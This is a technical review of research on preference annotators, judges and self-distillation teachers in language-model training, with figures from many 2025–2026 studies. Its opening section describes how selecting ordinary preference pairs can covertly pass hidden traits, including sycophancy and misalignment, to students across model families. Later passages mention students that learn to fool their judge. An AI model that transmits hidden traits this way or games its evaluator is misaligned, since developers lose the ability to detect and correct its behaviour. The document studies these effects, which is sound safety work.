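Giving the student a different backbone from the teacher's protects less against hidden traits when the data has meaning that many models share. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from ordinary preference datasets without changing any answer or label. They instructed a teacher to behave in some way, such as replying in Spanish, and kept the pairs for which the instruction most increased the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. A student trained on those pairs replied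 in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Training on the same selections also passed on the behaviour to students from other model families.

Each pair is only weakly linked to the target behaviour, but the selected pairs push the student in the same direction. If 25,000 pairs each push the student by 0.01 in one direction, the total is 250, whereas with random directions it would typically be about 1.6. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a model with 1 billion weights picked 25,000 pairs from 740,000, and DPO on them made students more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction. This selection is much stronger than that of an annotator that labels every pair it receives. Such selection matters most to developers who let a model filter their data or who download a dataset that somebody else has filtered.

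Tang and colleagues also found that a trait can pass between different models when the teacher gives the student its full next-token probabilities on the student's own text. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of the signal seems to have come from the probabilities of animal names, which a single score per answer doesn't reveal. When the researchers removed those names from a similar test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller model to the larger one.

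### Freezing, drift penalties and advance tests

Freezing the annotator doesn't stop this kind of transfer. The judges in these experiments kept the same weights throughout, so they applied the same slight preference at every update. Freezing prevents an annotator from picking up new traits from the student, but it doesn't remove the ones it already has.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't reliably prevent transfer either. Kim and Choi used one in all their main runs. In one group of six Qwen cells, the students hardly moved from their starting point, yet one cell still showed transfer. Feng and colleagues found that a larger β in DPO, which holds the student closer to the reference model, made the hidden preference in selected pairs transfer more strongly. With a small β, it didn't transfer at all. They suggest that a constrained student learns a simple change that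 fits many examples at once, such as a general liking for cats, while an unconstrained one can fit each example separately.

A frozen annotator is at least easier to test than one that keeps changing. Kim and Choi propose having the judge score a sample of the student's outputs under pairs of opposite instructions before training. The scores show whether each trait affects the judge's ranking and which way it would first push the student. Among the 12 cells with rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the three with the weakest alignment showed no transfer, and in the other nine the student began to move in the predicted direction. Two of those nine later reversed and ended up significantly against the judge, so a developer would need to repeat the test on the student's newer outputs. The developer also has to name the traits in advance, so the test may miss others that the judge has.

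## Self-distillation: frozen, slowly updated and current teachers

In self-rewarding training, two teams found little difference between a frozen annotator and one that changes with the student. Researchers have tested this choice more directly in on-policy self-distillation, which three teams proposed independently in January 2026. The student trains on its own current answers, which is what "on-policy" means, and a copy of the same model with extra information supplies target probabilities for each token.

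### How a model teaches itself

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review from August 2026, describe a training step roughly as follows:

1. The student gets a problem and writes an answer.
2. The teacher gets the same problem, the student's answer and some extra information, such as a reference solution. It writes nothing. At each position in the answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
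3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over all positions.
4. The training program changes the student's weights to reduce that distance.

Suppose at one position the student gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, while the teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, gives them 20% and 80%. With the loss in the review, the gradient with respect to each token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. The update therefore shifts probability from A to B.

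The extra information can also be feedback on the answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the same model gives lower probabilities to the tokens responsible for the mistake and barely changes the probabilities of the others. On a set of programming problems, the paper's method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

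The teacher can be far more capable than the student even though both start with the same weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct software tool for a user's request 42% of the time. With a worked example for the same request in its prompt, it chose correctly every time.

### What carries over to preference labels

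Like an annotator, a self-distillation teacher rates the student's answers and writes none of its own. But it gives the student much more information than a preference label, which carries one bit. For a 1,000-token answer, a Qwen3 teacher supplies 1,000 probability distributions, each over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. The student can therefore pick up the teacher's flaws faster and in more detail.

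A self-distillation teacher also pulls the student towards its own weights. Hübotter and colleagues show that the update favours a token according to the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Write $\phi$ for the teacher's weights, $\theta$ for the student's and $f$ for the extra information. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x,f)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x,f)}{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

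When the teacher sees information that the student doesn't, the training signal has two parts. One is the effect of that extra information. The other pulls the student towards what the teacher's weights would produce without it. This pull is zero if the teacher has the student's current weights. If the teacher is frozen at the start of training, the pull acts like a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

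Freezing a self-distillation teacher therefore both keeps the standard fixed and limits the student's drift. In preference training, the frozen annotator does the first and the reference model does the second. An annotator can also recognise a better answer than it could write. For both reasons, evidence that a frozen self-distillation teacher holds the student back is weak evidence that a frozen annotator would. The danger of copying the student into the model that rates it should carry over better to preference training, because it requires only that the rater's standards follow the student's.

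### Four rules for the teacher's weights

The studies compare four ways to set the teacher's weights after training step $t$:

| Rule | Teacher's weights |
|---|---|
| Frozen | $\phi_t = \phi_0$ |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | $\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\theta_t$ |
| Periodic copy | $\phi_t = \theta_t$ every $M$ steps, otherwise unchanged |
| Current student | $\phi_t = \theta_t$ |

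An EMA teacher takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the student's weights at every step. After $t$ steps, the starting weights still make up $(1-\alpha)^t$ of the average. At a rate of 0.05, their share falls to half in about 14 steps and to less than 1% after 100. At a rate of 0.0001, it takes about 6,900 steps to fall to half, so after a run of 300 steps it would still be 97% and the teacher would be practically frozen. The label "EMA" therefore means little without the rate and the length of the run. Some papers give the decay, $1-\alpha$, instead of the rate, so a decay of 0.95 is the same as a rate of 0.05.

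### The feedback loop

Suppose that the extra information always adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the teacher's weights would otherwise give a confident phrase, and that the student learns to match its teacher exactly. If the phrase starts with a probability of 50%, a frozen teacher gives it 62%, and the student stops there. If the developer then copies the student into the teacher, the extra information raises the teacher's probability from 62% to 73%. After ten rounds of training and copying, the student uses the phrase more than 99% of the time.

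An EMA slows this growth but doesn't stop it. At a rate of 0.05, the teacher closes 5% of the 0.5 gap at each step, or 0.025, so it takes 20 steps to move as far as a single copy would move it.

By the same arithmetic, a moving teacher can help when the extra information favours a correct reasoning step instead of a confident phrase. A frozen teacher then leaves the student at 62%, while a moving one takes it close to 100%. The update rule determines how often training repeats the effect of the extra information, whether that effect is good or bad. Real training is less regular because the effect changes along with the weights.

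Random changes can grow in a similar way. Shenfeld and colleagues describe how small fluctuations in the student's token probabilities enter a teacher that uses the student's current weights, then come back as training targets.

Some methods mix a frozen teacher with one that is updated during training. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a weighted average of the log-probabilities of the frozen and current teachers. With equal weights, the growth in the example would stop at log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%, because the frozen teacher's weight stays constant, whereas the starting model's weight in an EMA shrinks with each update. Hübotter and colleagues offer both this kind of mixture and an EMA, and report that either stabilises training.

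These methods block gradients through the teacher by treating its probabilities as fixed numbers when they calculate an update. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the extra information, much as training an annotator through the student's DPO loss could lower that loss by swapping labels. But the block applies only within a single update. Copying the student's updated weights into the teacher still changes the teacher, so the loop remains.

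Robert and Qader point out that blocking gradients was enough to prevent collapse in SimSiam, an image-recognition method, even without a slowly moving teacher. The experiments with language models have been less encouraging.

### An instruction-tuned student that did best with an EMA

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three of the rules, using worked examples as the extra information. With a frozen teacher, training was stable but the student consistently did worse. They attribute this to the teacher not reflecting what the student had learned. Training diverged when the current student was the teacher. An EMA teacher gave stable training and the best final performance. In their main experiments, they chose the EMA rate from 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05.

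Those experiments show that training with an EMA teacher can add a skill with little damage to others. Accuracy on chemistry questions rose from 32.1% to 70.2%, compared with 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning on the worked examples. The average on six older benchmarks fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 53.4%. The student went through the training questions only once or twice, so the result provides little evidence about slower drift over a long run.

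### A reasoning student that did better with a frozen teacher

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues found the opposite. An EMA teacher with a rate of 0.05 shortened the student's answers more sharply and lowered its accuracy more than a frozen teacher did. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. It trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems, and the teacher's prompt contained a correct solution that the student had written earlier.

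The frozen teacher was the less harmful choice, but when its prompt contained the full solution, the student's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, still fell by about 40% from its initial 54.7%. Training with GRPO instead raised accuracy to 56.0%.

Kim and colleagues trace the loss to missing expressions of doubt. On 100 problems, the model's unaided answers averaged 13,054 tokens, with 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". When the prompt included the full solution, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens, with 8.8 such words. The model doesn't need to search for a solution it already has, but a student that imitates these shorter answers stops checking its own work even when it has no solution to rely on.

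Two further tests support this explanation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view, and its AIME24 score fell to 20.2%. After the same training on 800 correct answers written without it, the model scored 51.0%. They also penalised the ten most typical words expressing doubt during GRPO, and performance fell again, though less than under self-distillation.

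For the confident phrase in the example above, a frozen teacher passes on a fixed amount of confidence, while an EMA teacher picks up the student's increased confidence and then reinforces it. Kim and colleagues describe the same feedback loop, but they compared only one EMA rate with the frozen teacher on this model.

### Copies, long runs and collapse

In *When Should the Teacher Move?* (June 2026), Guo, Bi and colleagues ran the widest comparison so far. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on 210 others. The teacher's extra information was a correct answer from the same batch or, if there was none, feedback from the environment.

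In 100-step runs by Guo and colleagues, copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps gave the best accuracy, 0.755. An EMA teacher with a rate of 0.04 scored 0.713, a frozen teacher 0.697, and a teacher copied from the student every second step 0.225. When the teacher was the current student, answers grew to an average of nearly 17,000 tokens by step 14, and the researchers ended the run. Gradients through the teacher were blocked in all of these runs, so blocking them isn't enough to keep training stable.

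Guo and colleagues argue that the teacher copied from the student every 50 steps did better than the EMA teacher because it stays completely frozen between copies. To rule out the teacher's age as the explanation, they chose an EMA rate that would make both teachers lag behind the student by about the same amount on average. The average lag is (50 − 1)/2, or 24.5 steps, for the copied teacher and (1 − 0.04)/0.04, or 24 steps, for the EMA teacher.

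The short runs are weak evidence for this explanation. In a 100-step run, copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps replaces the teacher only once before the end. Copying every 10 or 20 steps also keeps the teacher frozen between copies, but scored 0.669 and 0.629 respectively, below the EMA. The scores don't change smoothly with the interval, which suggests that chance had a large effect. Each score comes from a single run on 210 test questions, so its standard error can be as large as 3 points.

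Runs of 300 steps changed the ranking:

| Teacher | Best accuracy during the run | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| EMA, rate 0.04 | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Copy every 50 steps | 0.744 | 0.000 |
| Copied student, frozen from step 100 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Copy only after measured progress | 0.809 | 0.806 |

When the student was copied into the teacher every 50 steps, accuracy fell to zero at step 189. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the copy at step 150, which was made while the student was unstable and turned that behaviour into the new target. Later copies put the broken student into the teacher, so the run couldn't recover. With the same schedule, all three chemistry runs and all three biology runs collapsed, but the single runs on physics and tool use did not.

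The EMA student didn't collapse, but its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, rose from about 0.7 to 3.0. Its best score was 6 points higher than that of the student with the frozen teacher, though it finished slightly behind. The best scores are somewhat inflated because Guo and colleagues tested after every step and took the maximum.

These runs also give the clearest figures on how far a frozen teacher can hold a student back. The student with the frozen teacher finished 8 points behind the student with the best moving teacher. Replacing the teacher before step 100 and then freezing it permanently recovered half of that gap. The two frozen-teacher results come from one run each.

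The best schedule, Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh, copied the student into the teacher only when at least 30 steps had passed since the last copy, the average reward had risen by at least 0.05 since then, and the longest recent answers weren't unusually long compared with the average. In the main run, it copied the student at steps 45, 85 and 130, then kept the teacher frozen for the remaining 170 steps while accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806. A run without the reward condition collapsed at step 218. The reward came from an answer key, so the schedule updated the teacher only when a measure independent of the student had improved.

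The students of Guo and colleagues became long-winded or spread their probability too widely, while the student that Kim and colleagues observed became too brief and overconfident. A loop that copies the student can amplify either kind of drift.

### Video and images

*VISD* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating the teacher for a student with 7 billion weights that answers questions about videos. On one overall measure from the V-STAR benchmark, the student scored 48.9 with an EMA teacher, 44.8 with the current student as teacher and 42.8 with a copy of the student refreshed every 10 steps. The comparison didn't include a frozen teacher.

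Using the current student as the teacher didn't cause a breakdown here, probably because the teacher had less influence. A reward determined whether the tokens of an answer became more or less likely, and the teacher only adjusted the size of each change within set limits. Lin and colleagues also reduced the teacher's influence to zero during training. The three versions scored similarly while the teacher was active and diverged mainly afterwards, so the differences in their final scores may be due as much to chance as to the update rule.

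*D-OPSD* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied self-distillation to image generators with 4 and 6 billion weights. The student got a text prompt, while an EMA teacher also got the target image. For the larger generator, the method raised an automatic image-quality score from 3.51 to 3.80, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 2.42. This shows that an EMA teacher can work outside text, but because the comparison was between training methods, it doesn't show whether an EMA teacher is better than a frozen or current one.

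### Why the studies disagree

The extra information is one likely reason. Robert and Qader argue that the more directly it reveals the solution, the more the student learns shortcuts it can't use on its own. They also cite an experiment in which the same information harmed reasoning models and helped instruction-tuned ones. That fits the results above, where Shenfeld and colleagues' instruction-tuned student did best with an EMA teacher and Kim and colleagues' reasoning student did better with a frozen one.

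The range of tasks may also matter. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry dataset has only six main types of question, which appear in both training and testing, whereas their mathematics student was tested on new kinds of problem. A brief, confident style does little harm on familiar questions. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores. With 512 problems, it began to fall behind GRPO. But they kept the teacher frozen in those runs, so the results don't show whether the best update rule depends on the range of tasks.

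Run length explains part of the disagreement, even within one task. Robert and Qader warn that the known collapses appear only after several hundred steps, so a schedule that could later collapse can look like the best one in a short run.

The same EMA rate can also change a teacher at different speeds per question if batch sizes differ. Kim and colleagues used 256 questions per step in their mathematics experiment, and Guo and colleagues used 16 in their chemistry experiment. If each teacher updated once per step, the starting weights' share of the teacher halved after about 3,500 questions in the mathematics experiment and about 270 in the chemistry experiment. Robert and Qader cite work showing that developers must adjust the EMA rate when the batch size changes, and say that nobody has tested this for language-model teachers.

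Average accuracy can hide damage too. In one experiment that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The student had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of its rarer solutions. A teacher rule could therefore score higher on average accuracy while causing more of this loss.

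Guo and colleagues compared update rules while holding the teacher's extra information constant, but only for one model and one kind of information, mostly on narrow science tasks. Robert and Qader say that the field lacks a systematic comparison of this kind, and that Guo and colleagues gave the teacher no extra information. The second claim is mistaken, because Guo and colleagues' experimental details describe correct answers and feedback in the teacher's prompt.

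No study has yet varied the update rule together with the kind of information and the range of tasks. A useful experiment would train one student on both narrow and broad tasks with a frozen teacher, teachers updated at several EMA rates, and teachers copied from the student depending on measured progress. Each run should last several hundred steps and be repeated with several random seeds. The experiment should also test students with more than the 7 or 8 billion weights used in the language experiments. Including a teacher that only picks the better of two answers would show how much of the result applies to preference training.

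## Judges trained alongside the student

The main argument against freezing an annotator permanently is that the student changes and the annotator doesn't. As training continues, the student's answers become less like those the annotator judged reliably, and the annotator's errors on the new answers can lead to over-optimisation. Even without such errors, the annotator's verdicts can stop being useful for training. Suppose a training judge only accepts or rejects answers, and the student writes eight per prompt. Under GRPO, the student learns nothing from a group of eight that all get the same verdict. If each answer has an independent chance $p$ of acceptance, this happens with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 85% at $p = 0.98$. The student may still have much to improve by then, but this judge can rarely distinguish its better answers from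 its worse ones.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often all the answers in a group received identical rewards under an earlier method, EvoLM. In EvoLM, one Qwen3-8B model alternates between training as the student and as the rubric writer, while a frozen judge scores the answers against the rubrics. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups with identical rewards was 32% at step 200, stayed between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and reached 44% at step 1,000. The student's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the last 500 steps. The rubrics changed throughout this run, so regular updates alone don't keep a judge informative.

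### J-Zero: tasks, answers and a judge that changes between rounds

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) updates the judge itself. Its system has a "challenger" that writes tasks, a "solver" (the student) that answers them, and a training judge. The challenger and solver start from the same Qwen3 base model, with 4 or 8 billion weights. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-weight reward model built on Llama-3.1. "Zero" means the system creates all its own tasks and labels during training, but the judge had already learned from a large collection of curated preferences.

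Each iteration has four stages:

1. The challenger trains for 5 steps. Its reward is higher when the judge gives the solver's answers low scores, with deductions for repetitive or malformed tasks.
2. The challenger writes a larger pool of tasks, and the system keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most.
3. The solver trains on these tasks for 15 steps with GRPO, using the judge's scores as rewards.
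4. The judge trains for 8 steps on new preference pairs, then stays fixed until the same stage of the next iteration.

Chu and colleagues avoid training the judge on its own verdicts by labelling one answer in each pair as better according to how the models produced it. In half of the pairs, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver trains to answer well. In the other half, the challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer. The judge minimises $-\log\sigma(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-))$, where $J$ is its score, $y^+$ the answer labelled better and $y^-$ the other. This loss assumes the same model of choice as DPO.

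These labels rest on assumptions about the two procedures that were sometimes wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers but did not train on its verdicts. Claude preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 87.9% of cases at first and in about 66% later, when the tasks were harder. It preferred the combined answer to the direct one in only 21.1% of cases in the first iteration and in fewer than half until the fourth, before rising to 70% to 80% later. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of the first iteration's labels matched Claude's preferences.

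Updates on the pairs that compare the solver with the challenger can also strengthen the judge's mistakes, because the solver's answer still counts as the better one if the solver learns to fool the judge.

### J-Zero with a frozen judge

Chu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 4-billion-weight student and a judge that never changed, using the original judge and a smaller one with 3 billion weights:

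| Training judge | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 44.91 | 9.58 | 27.25 |
| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 | 34.54 |
| 8B, updated | 54.38 | 20.81 | 37.59 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 | 35.82 |
| 3B, updated | 52.62 | 22.33 | 37.48 |

With the larger judge, the frozen-judge and updated-judge runs improved at a similar pace for three iterations. The frozen-judge run then levelled off, while the updated-judge run kept improving through the tenth iteration. The frozen judge still produced about 70% of the total gain.

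Chu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the student reaching the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. The results for the smaller judge fit this explanation poorly. A weaker judge should reach its limit sooner, yet the student trained with the frozen 3B judge did better overall than the one trained with the frozen 8B judge. Differences of a point or two may be chance.

Qwen3.6-27B, a model related to the student, graded two of the four open-ended test sets. This affects the gains over the untrained model more than it affects the comparison between frozen and updated judges. On tasks with checkable answers, updating the larger judge added 1.66 points and updating the smaller one added 0.56.

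The larger judge's accuracy also rose on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, from 92.61% to 93.95%. Nearly all of the gain came from "hard" pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on these rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while on "easy" pairs, where the better answer is the more elaborate one, it fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. A judge that relied less on style would show this pattern. Relying less on style should make a judge more useful in training, though accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to that usefulness.

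### RACE: new rubrics for a frozen judge

Chen and colleagues' own method, RACE, keeps the scoring model frozen but changes the criteria it applies. One Qwen3-8B model again alternates between student and rubric writer, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B model scores the answers. The 8B model switches roles based on the rewards instead of a fixed schedule. When too many groups have high and nearly identical rewards, it trains as a rubric writer until its rubrics stop improving, then returns to training as a student. The student phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second.

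The rubric writer trains on groups whose answers differed but whose rewards hardly did. From each group, RACE keeps the answers with the highest and lowest scores. A new rubric earns

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two scores under the old rubric, $m$ is the gap under the new one, and "clip" limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the old scores were 0.80 and 0.78. A rubric that gives 0.82 and 0.77 earns the full reward of 1. A rubric that gives 0.77 and 0.79 earns −0.4, even if the second answer really is better. If the old scores were exactly equal, a fixed rule picks the "better" answer, and the rubric writer learns to justify an arbitrary order.

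RACE thus restores differences between the scores without checking that those differences are correct. Even so, after 500 updates, the student trained with RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks with checkable answers, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 70.1 for rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. Some of this gain comes from leaving uninformative groups out of the student's updates, since the average fell to 70.8 when Chen and colleagues put them back.

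Two other methods in the comparison also update the rubric writer, and both did worse than fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1, which scored 71.0. RLCER, which trains the student and the rubric writer together, scored 68.6. Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the judge on preference labels, scored 70.8.

### ARCO: step scores that must add up to the outcome

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, linked the evaluator to results that the student can't influence by sounding convincing. Their student answers questions that require several searches. For each search and for the final answer, an evaluator writes three criteria and gives a score between −1 and 1. The student trains on these scores. The evaluator trains to make the scores $s_t$ for one attempt add up to the outcome $R$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

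$$\Bigl(\sum_t s_t - R\Bigr)^2.$$

Suppose the evaluator scores two searches and an answer 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.6. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.36 and the update lowers the scores. If it is right, the loss is 0.16 and the update raises them. The evaluator therefore learns to give lower scores to steps that look good but lead to wrong answers. However, the outcome determines only the total, so the evaluator could match it by giving every search 0 and the final answer the whole reward, which would leave the student with no feedback on its searches.

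ARCO updates the student and the evaluator on the same batch of attempts, so the evaluator changes as often as the student. Before that, both learn from examples supplied by OpenAI models, and the student trains on outcomes alone for the first few epochs. ARCO also penalises the evaluator for drifting from a frozen copy of its initial version, which keeps its criteria readable. Without this penalty, the evaluator could lower its loss by writing meaningless criteria that happened to produce convenient scores.

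With Qwen3-4B as the student, ARCO answered 42.8% of 500 HotpotQA questions correctly. The best method trained only on outcomes reached 41.0%, and the best one with rubrics and a frozen judge reached 38.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but ARCO also came first in the other five combinations of student and dataset. The frozen judges scored whole attempts instead of single steps, so part of ARCO's lead may come from finer feedback. Tian and colleagues removed or simplified the rubrics in their main ablations but didn't freeze ARCO's evaluator, so it's unclear how much updating the evaluator helped. An evaluator with 0.6 billion weights worked as well as one with 4 billion, which would make sense if the outcomes supplied most of the useful information.

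### A robot's reward model

There is a more controlled comparison in robotics. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) warns that training can reinforce an evaluator's error, which the robot then acts on in the physical world. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refitting the reward model to the robot's recent attempts gives better results.

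The reward model takes recent camera images as input and predicts the probability that the robot will complete its task. The true outcome is known only at the end of an attempt, so the training target for each earlier moment is the prediction for the next moment, made by a slowly updated copy of the reward model. This works because the current probability must equal the average of the probabilities that may follow. If the chance of success is equally likely to become 90% or 30%, it is 60% now. The slow copy resembles an EMA teacher, but it averages the reward model's weights instead of the student's, and each chain of predictions ends in an observed success or failure.

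On real manipulation tasks, Wu and colleagues alternated between refitting the reward model on new attempts and training the robot's policy, the student here. Compared with keeping the reward model fixed, refitting raised the overall success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points, and by 15 to 20 points in unfamiliar conditions. Both methods used the same accumulated attempts and the same amount of policy training, so the refitting itself probably caused the improvement. The result may not carry over to preference training, because it is much easier to establish whether a robot completed a task than which of two essays is better.

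Other robot training does not update the judge. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that freezes a separate copy of the initial model and uses it to compute rewards and detect success while the robot's policy trains.

### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI updated a critic while training Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. Kimi's announcement describes the model as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers. The company updated that critic using the model's current attempts at checkable tasks. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the method, the critic first learned from public and in-house preference data, and it ranks answers by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes the updates as grounding the critic's subjective judgements in objective results.

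The design relies on transfer between tasks, but a critic that gets better at recognising correct programs won't necessarily get better at judging essays. None of these descriptions includes a measurement of how much the updates helped.

### The case for freezing

In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately froze their judge. Their student translates between representations of chemicals, for example by describing a molecule in words. The judge is a copy of the initial student. Given the description, it assigns a probability to each token of the original molecule, and the reward is the average log-probability of those tokens. A vague description gets a low reward because it fits many molecules.

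Kong and colleagues give two reasons for freezing the judge. A reward that shifts during training can obscure which of the student's choices earned it and destabilise training. They also wanted the judge to be a "strict control variable", so that they could attribute any improvement to the student rather than to both models changing together.

The problem of attribution is easy to see in the scores. Let $J_0$ and $J_1$ be the judge before and after an update, and let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the student's answers before and after training. The change in the average score has two parts:

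$$J_1(y_1) - J_0(y_0) = \bigl[J_0(y_1) - J_0(y_0)\bigr] + \bigl[J_1(y_1) - J_0(y_1)\bigr].$$

Suppose the student's score rises from 6.0 to 7.0 after both the student and the judge are trained. If the old judge gives the new answers only 6.4, then 0.4 points of the rise come from the change in the answers and 0.6 from the change in the judge. With a frozen judge, the whole rise comes from the answers. A developer who updates the judge can still separate the two effects by having the old version score the new answers, as Zhou did. But neither freezing the judge nor rescoring with the old version shows whether the answers improved.

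To tell whether updating the judge improved quality, a developer needs an independent test and a second run with a frozen judge. Chu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both made this comparison. The need for this comparison is a good reason to include a frozen run in an experiment, but a weaker reason to freeze the judge in every run.

Kong and colleagues also tried an iterative version that changes the judge between phases. After the student has learned to translate in one direction, its improved weights become the frozen judge for training in the other direction. Performance kept improving in both directions over four rounds on reaction data. As a promising next step, they suggest updating the judge through an exponential moving average (EMA) or in alternation with the student's training.

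A frozen judge may be enough for short runs. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a Qwen-3.5-35B student to propose ideas for improving machine-learning programs, with rewards only from a frozen critic. The critic predicted several times whether each idea would improve the result, and the majority prediction decided the reward. The critic gave a useful signal in runs of about 40 steps, most clearly on a graph-generation task.

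### What the judge learns from

Most of these systems limit the shifting of the reward by keeping the judge fixed for at least part of the student's training. They differ more in the evidence behind each update:

| System | What changes besides the student | When | Evidence for the update | Judge fixed during the student's steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-Zero | Task writer and training judge | Once per iteration | Pairs ordered by how the models produced the answers | Yes |
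| RACE | Rubric writer | When rewards become too similar | The frozen judge's earlier ranking | The scoring model is; the rubric writer shares the student's weights and changes with them |
| ARCO | Evaluator and its criteria | After every batch | Whether the final answer was right | Only within a batch |
| Wu and colleagues' robots | Reward model | Between rounds | Observed success or failure | Yes |
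| Kimi K2 | Critic | Throughout reinforcement learning | Attempts at checkable tasks | No |
| Round-trip training, basic | Nothing | Never | None | Yes |
| Round-trip training, iterative | Judge | Between phases | A copy of the student, trained to make its original input recoverable | Yes |

An update can correct a judge only if it brings information that the judge lacks. Suppose a judge orders 70% of pairs correctly. Training on its own verdicts can make it more confident, but can't identify the 30% it gets wrong. If independent evidence is right for 80% of pairs, it disagrees with the judge on 38% of them and is right in 63% of those disagreements, so following it improves the judge. If the evidence is right for only 55% of pairs, it is right in just 34% of disagreements, and following it makes the judge worse. J-Zero's first labels were about 55% accurate by Claude's standard, which may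 be one reason why the updated judge had no clear lead in the early iterations.

The results broadly fit this argument. The robots' reward model learned from observed outcomes and clearly beat a fixed one. Some methods that update rubrics did worse than fixed rubrics. In the self-judging runs of Rentschler and Roberts, having a few known answers mattered more than whether the judge was frozen. RACE shows that updates without outside evidence can also help, at least over 500 student updates. These comparisons are indirect because the systems differ in many other ways. A direct test would update one copy of a judge on its own verdicts and another on outside evidence.

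The outside evidence also has to cover what the student currently writes. Wu and colleagues collected new outcomes in every round, so their evidence reflected the robot's current behaviour. Open-ended writing has no such outcomes, but a developer can have people or an unrelated model check a sample of the judge's training labels in each round. In J-Zero, such a check would have kept the combined answers out of the judge's training until the fourth iteration, when most of their labels became correct.
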